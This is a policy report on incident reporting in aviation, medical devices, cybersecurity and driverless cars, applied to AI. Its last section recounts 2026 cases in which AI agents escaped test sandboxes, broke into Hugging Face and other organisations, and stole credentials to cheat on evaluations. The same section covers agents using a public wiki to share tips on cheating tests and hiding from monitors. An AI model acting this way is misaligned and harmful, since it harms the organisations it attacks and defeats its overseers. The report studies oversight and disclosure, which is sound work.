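Flying has become much safer since 1976, but this is weak evidence for the claim, common among supporters of AI incident reporting, that ASRS deserves some of the credit. Fatal accidents per flight were already falling steeply in the 1960s, when airlines switched to jets. The crash of TWA Flight 514, which led to ASRS, also soon led the FAA to require airliners to carry an alarm that sounds when they fly too close to the ground. Either or both could explain any later drop in crashes into mountains.

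NASA credits ASRS with a role in several larger changes, including crew training that encourages junior pilots to speak up and the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which forbids unnecessary conversation at critical stages of a flight. But that rule also followed a 1974 crash in Charlotte, in which the pilots had been chatting during the approach. NASA acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* attributes the industry's safety record to technology, operating practices, regulation and a professional workforce, without assigning a share to any of them.

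The number of reports is not a measure of success. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now usually gets more than 10,000, while flying has become safer. A fall in reports can also mislead. When reports of regulatory violations at charter operators declined in 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which helps run a separate reporting programme, listed safer flying as one possible reason but cautioned that employees might simply be taking part less (AIN, 2025). A year later, the foundation concluded that its data could be used to direct attention to where risk was concentrated, but not yet to quantify how much the risk had changed (ACSF, 2026).

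Some kinds of event are nearly always reported. In the longer version of their study, Wei and Heim (2025) cite an estimate that the FAA receives reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. A bird strike usually leaves a dent, though, and admitting to one causes little embarrassment. Hospitals report a much smaller share of their own errors.

A bigger problem is that organisations can receive warnings and not act on them. In October 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual. The day before the crash, a different crew had dealt with the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely, but their written report did not mention some of the most important symptoms. In November, an American captain complained to ASRS that the manual was "almost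 criminally insufficient". Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157 people.

In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft had come close to each other there. The FAA already had the data but had not moved the helicopter route. Daleo's *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National* (November 2026) reported that some of the hazards behind the collision remained. AIN's *Task Group* (2026) noted an unresolved conflict over the altitude requirements for the routes.

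The number of minor incidents also doesn't reliably track the number of serious ones. Ryan (2026) reported in *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* that total runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway, fell slightly that year while the most dangerous kind rose sharply. Broderick reported in *Daily Memo* that the worldwide accident rate fell in 2025 but the fatal accident rate rose.

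Reporting probably makes flying safer, mostly through hundreds of small repairs like the repainted X at Los Angeles. Nobody has shown how much of the long decline in accidents is due to reporting. The repairs depend on someone with authority reading the alert and acting on it, and a law that only requires reports doesn't ensure that anyone will do so.

### What may not carry over to AI

The NRC deals with a few dozen companies, all of which need its licence. About as few companies develop the most capable AI models, so reports that name the company and have short deadlines could work for them too. Anonymous reporting would be harder. NASA can hide an airline's identity in a report about a confusing taxiway by removing its name, because many airlines use the taxiway, but a detailed report about a frontier model would often reveal its developer even without the name.

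Further down the chain, there are thousands of firms and many more users. Wei and Heim note that harm from general-purpose AI can occur in almost any industry, so no single agency would know everyone who might report it. The hospital staff who notice the dropped negations need something closer to ASRS, which accepts reports from anyone.

Pilots file reports partly to protect their licences, since the FAA can offer not to act against the licences of those who report. Engineers at AI companies have no such licence, so a safe harbour for AI would have to offer something else, such as lower fines for the company. Pilots also have unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes. Wei and Heim note that the AI industry has almost no unions, and that competition may discourage its companies from sharing information. They also worry that cooperation as close as that between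 the FAA and the airlines could let AI companies capture their regulator.

**Shared designs.** Hundreds of airlines fly the same few types of aircraft, so a lesson from one crew helps the others. Many AI products likewise share a base model. A neutral body that received a report from each of the forty hospitals could match them, as NASA's analysts do. But firms that adapt the model also change how it behaves, so a fault in one product may not exist in another. Developers also replace models more often than airports change taxiways, so the model may no longer be in use by the time an analyst reads the report.

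Airliner crashes are easier to reconstruct than a language model's mistakes. Aviation regulators require airliners to carry recorders, which survive most crashes, because they don't expect to learn much from a crash without them. Investigators can also lay out the wreckage in a hangar. A language model may give a different answer to the same input on the second attempt, so if it summarized a doctor's recording incorrectly, an investigator who replays the recording may get a correct summary. The developer may also have withdrawn the version that made the mistake. Storing the input, the instructions and the model's version number with every summary would solve part of this problem.

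## Incident reporting in medicine, cybersecurity and self-driving cars

The agencies that oversee medical devices, computer networks and self-driving cars usually have nobody on site, unlike the American nuclear regulator, which has inspectors inside the plants. These agencies therefore learn of most failures from the company whose product or system failed. The state AI laws put regulators in much the same position.

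### Medical devices

In the United States, reports about faulty devices go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out the main duties:

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline after learning of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A death or serious injury that its device may have caused, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | FDA | 30 days |
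| Manufacturer | An event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital | A death that a device may have caused | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A serious injury | Manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A malfunction that hurt nobody | No duty | None |

Suppose the hospital's transcription tool counted as a medical device under US law, and a pharmacist noticed that it had left out a "not" before the patient took the drug. The hospital would not have to tell anyone. If it did tell the records company, the company would have to report the fault to the FDA if a repeat would be likely to cause serious injury. Pilots send NASA thousands of reports of near misses a month, but the FDA would learn of this one only if busy hospital staff chose to report it.

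The FDA receives over two million device reports a year and reviews all of them, according to its guide *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. Most go into a public database called MAUDE, which the agency often uses when it issues safety warnings. Over 95% of the reports in MAUDE come from manufacturers, according to Schneider (2025) in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*.

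Manufacturers often report adverse events late. A 2025 study in *The BMJ* examined 4.4 million reports that manufacturers filed between September 2019 and December 2022. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* leads with the claim that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but more than half of those had missing or invalid dates, so nobody can tell when they were due. About 600,000 were definitely late, or 16% of the reports with usable dates. Two-thirds of the late reports arrived more than six months after the manufacturer heard of the event.

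Three manufacturers accounted for over half of the late reports, so the FDA could probably fix much of the problem by pursuing a few companies. MedTech Dive reported that the researchers recommended more active enforcement.

Reports filed on time can still be of little use. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes a newer BMJ study of "summary reports", which let a manufacturer report many events at once. In 57% of them, the manufacturer recorded an adverse event without identifying any problem with the device or its use. In 11%, it wrongly marked the report as covering a single event, which kept nearly 12,000 events out of the count. The FDA announced in 2019 that it was ending its summary reporting programme, but it kept accepting such reports under unpublished exemptions.

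Reports about AI devices have similar gaps. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 reports and found many blank or "no information" entries in important fields.

### Drug reactions

A doctor who sees a bad reaction to a drug may tell the FDA or the manufacturer, but doesn't have to. If the manufacturer hears of a reaction that is both serious and missing from the drug's label, it must tell the FDA within 15 days, as Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015) explains. FDA staff look for patterns in the reports, and the agency publishes a list of *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. The agency may then change the label or, rarely, take the drug off the market.

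Manufacturers mostly meet this deadline. *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) found that about 10% of the reports were late, and that reports involving a death were more likely to be late.

Far more information is lost before the manufacturer's reporting deadline starts to run. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries, each of which had searched intensively for drug reactions in a group of patients and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of reactions had not been reported. In studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%. These studies are more than twenty years old, and online forms may have improved reporting since.

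Harm from medical devices also seems to be underreported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of healthcare staff and found that about 45% had come across harm linked to a device, while about 17% had ever reported any. The two figures come from different sets of surveys, and results varied widely within each set, so the gap is only a rough guide to the extent of underreporting.

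Shortening the manufacturer's deadline from 15 days to three would not uncover a reaction that no doctor reports. The 72-hour deadlines in the New York and Illinois AI laws have the same limitation, because the 72 hours begin only when the developer learns of an incident.

### Why a count of reports is not a rate of harm

A buyer who compares two products by their number of reports can easily pick the worse one. If every report describes a separate, genuine event, then

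N = p × r × D, and therefore r = N / (p × D),

where N is the number of reports, r is the true rate of harm per use, D is the number of uses and p is the share of events that somebody reports. A public database gives only N. Take two invented transcription tools:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of dropped negations (N) | 30 | 10 |
| Summaries written (D) | 3,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Share of errors that staff report (p) | 50% | 5% |
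| Actual errors (N ÷ p) | 60 | 200 |
| Errors per 100,000 summaries | 2 | 100 |

Tool B is fifty times as dangerous as Tool A, but Tool A has three times as many reports because it has more customers and they are more conscientious about reporting.

Researchers can sometimes get the denominator for an incident rate, such as the number of devices sold, from the manufacturer. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer*, a study of a gel that protects the rectum during radiotherapy, used the maker's yearly sales figures. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* had no count of procedures, so it could not calculate a rate or compare rival devices.

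The share of events that get reported is harder to estimate. In the middle half of Hazell and Shakir's studies, between 82% and 98% of reactions went unreported. Ten reports could therefore represent anywhere from about 56 to 500 events.

The share of problems that get reported can also change suddenly. In June 2021, Philips recalled millions of breathing machines because the foam inside could crumble. Before the recall, it had sent the FDA 30 reports of that problem in ten years, but the agency received over 116,000 between April 2021 and September 2023. The increase reflected more reporting rather than a matching deterioration in the foam, as patients had heard about the recall and Philips was reviewing its old complaints.

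Some reports also describe harm that the device did not cause, because the FDA accepts reports based on suspicion. That is the right policy for catching problems early, but it makes the total even harder to interpret.

### Cyberattacks and overlapping deadlines

Organisations that suffer a cyberattack may have to report it to several authorities. Three of the best-known reporting duties come from the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), the EU's NIS2 directive and a 2023 rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets.

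| | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours after reasonably believing it happened; 24 hours after paying | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and health | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after that | A national authority or emergency response team |
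| SEC rule | Companies with shares listed in the US | An incident that the company judges important to investors | Four business days after that judgement | Everybody |

Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but the duty to report does not begin until CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final version. It sent that version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA.

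Regulators also respond to reports differently. CISA is supposed to use what it learns to warn other likely targets. CIRCIA stops regulators from punishing an organisation on the basis of its report alone, and lets CISA subpoena one that fails to report. Under NIS2, the authority should reply to an early warning within 24 hours if it can, and offer advice if the victim asks. The SEC can sue a company that misleads investors, but it doesn't offer help.

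Suppose attackers lock the files of an American hospital group that has shares listed in New York and clinics in Germany, and staff find out at nine on Monday morning. With CIRCIA in force, the group might have to send the German authorities an early warning by nine on Tuesday, and send both them and CISA a fuller report by nine on Thursday. If it paid a ransom, it would have to report the payment within 24 hours. Once it decided that the attack mattered to investors, it would have four business days to tell them. If patients' records had leaked, European and American privacy laws would require further notices. The staff who know enough to write these reports would also be trying to get the wards running again.

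The example is realistic. In 2023, the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal duties to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that each agency has its own deadline and definition of an incident. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reports that another 72-hour duty, for federal contractors, was close to completion in October.

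Governments know that incident reporting requirements overlap. The US national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA into the existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)). CIRCIA also allows one report to satisfy two agencies if the agencies agree to share it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single website for incident reports under several EU laws.

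Early reports are also often wrong. In February 2024, the American insurer UnitedHealth told investors it suspected that hackers associated with a foreign state had attacked its subsidiary Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments. A criminal gang was in fact responsible. In July, the company told the US health department that the breach had affected 500 people. This figure was a placeholder, and the estimate later rose to about 190 million.

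NIS2 sensibly staggers its reporting deadlines. Within 24 hours, the victim need only report whether it suspects a crime and whether the incident could affect other countries. It must submit an assessment of the damage within 72 hours, and can leave the cause for the final report. Authorities need the first report quickly to warn other hospitals and an accurate final report to understand the attack, so a single deadline would serve one of these purposes badly.

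Publishing an early report has its own risks. Investors may trade on a guess, and the attackers can read the report too. After the SEC rule took effect, some companies used the form for important incidents before deciding whether their own incident was important. In May 2024 an SEC official asked them to stop, because investors might begin to overlook the incidents that mattered.

### Self-driving cars

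Since June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required carmakers and operators to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. The order covers driverless cars and cars with advanced driver assistance, in which the software steers and brakes but a human must supervise. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company cannot leave out a crash because the software handed control back to the driver at the last moment.

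NHTSA amended the order in 2025, with effect from June of that year:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes, such as those involving a death, a hospital visit or a pedestrian | Report in one day, update after ten | One report in five days |
| Minor crashes of driverless cars | Monthly report | Monthly report, if damage probably exceeds $1,000 |
| Driver-assistance crashes in which the only trigger was that a car needed towing | Report | No report |

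A five-day reporting deadline gives companies time to check their data, and exempting minor damage such as scraped bumpers saves everyone some work. There is less reason to exempt driver-assistance crashes in which a vehicle is towed, because these can be violent and some would have come close to being worse.

NHTSA's defect investigators read the reports, and the agency publishes most of the data. The first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance over about ten months, 273 of them involving Teslas. NHTSA warned readers not to rank companies by these figures. Tesla had many more such cars on the road than most rivals, and its cars sent crash data to the company automatically, while other carmakers often relied on customer complaints. Both D and p in the formula above were therefore probably higher for Tesla. Despite this automatic collection, Tesla reported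 numerous crashes months late, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into the delays in August 2025. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over to the kerb with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres). She was seriously injured.

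By the next morning, about 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. Staff met federal, state and city officials that day and tried to show them the full video, but did not mention the dragging aloud. In several meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing the video properly.

Cruise's written report to NHTSA met the one-day deadline and described the collision, but left out the dragging. Its ten-day update also omitted it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency and then asked Cruise for the full video. Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the whole recording at the first meeting.

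| Date | Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspension of its driverless permits |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement to avoid prosecution, in which Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report |

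The financial penalties came to about $2.1 million, a small sum compared with the over $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits harmed Cruise much more. The company stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though it cited cost and competition as its reasons.

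Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive them. Cruise was paying the firm, so its findings deserve some caution. But even by the firm's account, Cruise sent an incomplete report while dozens of its employees knew the missing fact.

Cruise had the facts before it filed, so more time would not have helped. The omission came to light through a video recording, and the false account might have stood if Cruise had not kept the video or if regulators had lacked the legal power to demand it. Officials who receive a report about an AI model will usually need the model's logs to check it.

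### From receiving reports to learning from them

For years, surgeons could not see some of the FDA's evidence about surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations. *Hidden Harm*, a 2019 KFF Health News investigation, describes how the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski saw a stapler lock up during an operation, searched the FDA's public database and found few similar cases. In 2016, that database received 84 reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions, while manufacturers sent nearly 10,000 malfunction reports to a separate database that only the FDA could open.

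An FDA spokeswoman said the closed programme had let the agency review events more efficiently without any loss of quality. The programme may have improved reviewing in this way, but it did not help surgeons choose a stapler. After the investigation, the FDA published the hidden data, and in 2021 it tightened its requirements for staplers used inside the body.

NHTSA did better with Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Crash reports and other accounts showed Waymo's cars hitting gates, chains and similar barriers that a competent driver would avoid. Each crash was minor and might have looked like bad luck on its own. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. Waymo changed its software and, a year after the investigation opened, formally recalled about 1,200 cars. NHTSA had read the reports together, had the power to demand an explanation, and was dealing with a company that could update every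 car.

Reports are easier to compare when they use the same terms. CISA's new form, which Mascellino describes, asks victims to classify an attack using ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. Two companies that would have described the same intrusion differently can now choose the same category. AI has no equally settled vocabulary for failures, so one hospital might report a dropped negation as a "transcription error" and another as a "hallucination".

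Making use of incident reports also takes staff. CISA had hundreds of critical vacancies in September 2026, though it was about to fill them (Geller, 2026). CIRCIA could bring the agency many more reports, and an understaffed agency might do little more than file them.

Even a well-staffed agency learns nothing about events that nobody reports. An editorial published with the 2025 BMJ study therefore called for "active surveillance", in which investigators search routine health records for signs of harm. The equivalent for the transcription tool would be to compare a random sample of recordings with their summaries every month. This would require funding and either patients' consent or strong privacy protection. But it would catch errors that no nurse had noticed, and because the sample size is known, the hospital could also calculate an error rate.

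## The AI incidents of 2026 and who was told

Between April and July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into the computer systems of at least five outside organisations. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself using software tools. Neither company intended these intrusions. OpenAI's agents also took over pages of a small German website. Enough dates are public to work out how long the companies took to notice most of these events, whom they told and who told the public first.

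### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It had tried to keep the test machines off the internet, but the models found a way out. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to cheat on the test. Over the next two days they took login credentials and some private data.

OpenAI had seen signs of this behaviour weeks earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. In late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed a shared service, the security team opened an incident, repaired the service and let the tests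 resume. The people leading that response did not know that the agents were communicating, even though the internal team had noticed it in May. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several such signs.

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies then discovered that they were investigating the same event:

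1. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
2. On 19 July, a security alert flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Nobody connected it with Hugging Face.
3. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and got in touch again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because the intruder had taken them. It had also come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.
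4. On 21 July, OpenAI told the public that its models were responsible.

OpenAI went public within a day of making the connection, but its first account needed some correction. In it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". This was true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had already caught the break-in on its own servers, as OpenAI acknowledged later in the same statement. OpenAI also called the more capable of the models "pre-release", but explained a week later that it had never planned to release that model. On 28 July, OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and said it would continue to notify the services' owners.

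The victim's chief executive, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release more details of the attack so that others in the industry could study them, according to IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no timeline. The report came out on 26 August, 36 days after the first statement.

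### METR's investigation

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an investigation on the same day. Just after the incident, it had set out what independent investigators would need to find out why an agent misbehaved. The list, as The Decoder summarised it, included more than METR then agreed with OpenAI on 29 July.

| What METR said investigators need | What OpenAI gave it |
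|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI had locked away |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI said it had not redacted |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing: how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |

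METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains the terms in some detail. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice, partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data, and METR thought this greatly improved the report.

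The three investigators had seven questions to answer, one of them added at OpenAI's request: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the earlier activity in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR also agreed not to examine whether the safeguards worked, whether there had been similar incidents, or how well OpenAI had investigated. It therefore had no mandate to find out why the warning from late May had no effect.

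METR found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. It also departed from its host's account of the motive. OpenAI had said in July that the agents wanted the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored, because they already had a way to produce answers and feared that the scoring system would notice the cheating.

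Three people could not read that much material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. METR caught the model making errors and describing one agent's plainly deceptive conduct too charitably. METR did not notice the model lying but could not rule it out.

OpenAI did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admitted that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly out of concern that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stood by its conclusions.

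Critics thought the arrangement was too weak. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who said that METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that METR would want to stay on good terms with the company. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the arrangement to a plane crash investigation in which somebody has already destroyed the wreckage. The comparison is a bit unfair, since OpenAI handed over most of the relevant transcripts. But METR could not demand records or choose its own questions, as US accident investigators at the NTSB can.

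### The German wiki

Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Less than two weeks after METR published this, one such board was in the news.

DseWiki is a largely dormant German website about programming that anyone can edit. According to Nolan, OpenAI's agents used it for about two months to swap tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. They made more than 15,000 edits. When the site's moderators started deleting the pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup page.

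The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, reconstructed the episode from the site itself. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had found out and shut the agents down.

OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, which does not fully address the accusation about executives. The company did not say when it had learned of the activity.

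On 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer. The Commission may therefore have known about the wiki while American legislators were still asking.

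OpenAI replied that the industry has no standard for disclosing incidents in which models behave in unintended ways. That is a reasonable point. The agents did not steal anyone's data from the wiki, and a company that announced every odd thing its models did in training would make the important cases hard to find. But these agents had left a test environment and caused work for strangers, who had no explanation of what was happening to their site. In September, OpenAI announced its own framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases.

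### Australia's Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling the retrieved information "not particularly sensitive". OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

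The government was angrier about how it found out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) pieces together the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November:

- **By 12 August**, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a review that covered billions of past agent runs.
- **10 September**: OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare payments, keeps for security tips from the public.
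- **11 September**: The agency's staff saw the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September**: They confirmed that the website had the weakness OpenAI described.
- **19 September**: The prime minister's office heard about it.
- **22 September**: OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing. Until then, the government had not been confident that it knew what the agent had done.
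- **24 September**: The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach.

*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and the choice of a public mailbox. OpenAI replied that it had notified the affected organisations and was helping them investigate.

Using the mailbox is easier to defend than the delay. The mailbox was meant for reports of security weaknesses, and OpenAI's email described one and offered evidence and a briefing. But OpenAI called the matter a "security vulnerability", so someone sorting through public tips would have had to read further to learn that an AI agent had already used it. A phone call to the agency's head of security would have been hard to overlook.

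The Australian government accounts for nine of the 92 days between the breach and the news reaching the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to write the email. It published its long account of the Hugging Face attack in the middle of those 29 days, so it had people who understood the subject. It may have been checking the facts or working through many other cases from the same review. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other Australian government systems might also have been compromised.

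Australia set up a taskforce, which will also consider whether anyone committed a crime. The inquiry will have to examine why the country's own security agencies noticed nothing for almost three months.

### Anthropic's two reports

OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to start reviewing its own records two days later, on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three cases in which its Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations. It tried to notify the organisations on 27 July but reached only two of them, and it published a report on 30 July.

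Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test transcripts. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that helped run the tests, had left the connection open. As a result, the models attacked real companies, which they took to be part of the exercise. Anthropic took full responsibility and said it had found no evidence of lasting harm.

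The tests took place between April and July, according to the OECD's AI incident database entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* notes that neither Anthropic nor the victims detected the intrusions at the time. Anthropic responded quickly once it looked, but some of the intrusions may have been three months old by then.

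*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) covers milder cases. In some, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. In others, it got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

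Anthropic did not name any of the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names readers have to rely on Anthropic's own judgement that the effects were "minimal". In the Medicare case, by contrast, journalists could question the victim.

### How long each notice took

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three organisations |
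|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 19 June | April to July |
| Developer recognised it | 20 July | By 12 August | 24 July |
| Developer told the victim | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July |
| From event to notice | 9 days | 83 days | Up to nearly four months |
| From recognition to notice | Same day | At least 29 days | 3 days |
| First public account | 16 July, by the victim | 24 September, by the victim's government | 30 July, by the developer |

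The wiki is missing from the table because OpenAI did not say when it learned of the agents' activity there.

Four cases became public between July and September. The victim's side went public first in two of them, and journalists did in one. Only Anthropic broke the news of its own incident. In the Medicare case, OpenAI told the victim, which had noticed nothing. Hugging Face already knew about the break-in, and the wiki's moderators could see the strange edits.

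In all three cases in the table, the developer recognised what its agents had done to other organisations only after the event. The records existed, but nobody was reading them closely enough at the time. Anthropic searched its transcripts because a competitor had published an embarrassing statement, which shows that publication can prompt other developers to check their own records, as well as inform the public. A list of known incidents, like a count of medical device reports, therefore depends heavily on who has looked.

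Governments learned of these cases through a report to the European Commission, a briefing for the White House, and an email to a public inbox at Services Australia. Combs (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI declined to comment on the Hugging Face attack.

### Who held which facts

No single organisation could have given a full account of the Hugging Face attack in mid-July. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, which recorded their actions and aims. Hugging Face knew which servers an intruder had entered and which credentials the intruder had taken. The agents had also launched part of the attack from a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and only Modal could confirm that its wider platform was intact. They had stored files in an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. OpenAI's and Hugging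 Face's investigations were connected because someone compared lists of stolen credentials.

The Anthropic incidents also involved an outside testing firm. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that all three happened in tests run with Irregular. Each company could have assumed that the other had dealt with the internet connection, and a rule that binds only the developer would not have required the tester to disclose anything. The victims had the least information. Even if they had spotted an intruder, they would have had little reason to suspect a safety test at an AI company.

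OpenAI did report the flaws that the agents had exploited in Artifactory, a program it uses to distribute software to its test machines, to the program's maker, JFrog. It reported the first by 8 July, before the attack on Hugging Face had begun, and later worked with JFrog to test the repairs. Security teams have a well-established routine for reporting flaws to suppliers. OpenAI followed much the same routine with Services Australia, so in September the agency received a tip about a vulnerability, although an AI agent had entered its systems in June.

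## Whether AI incident rules catch what happens

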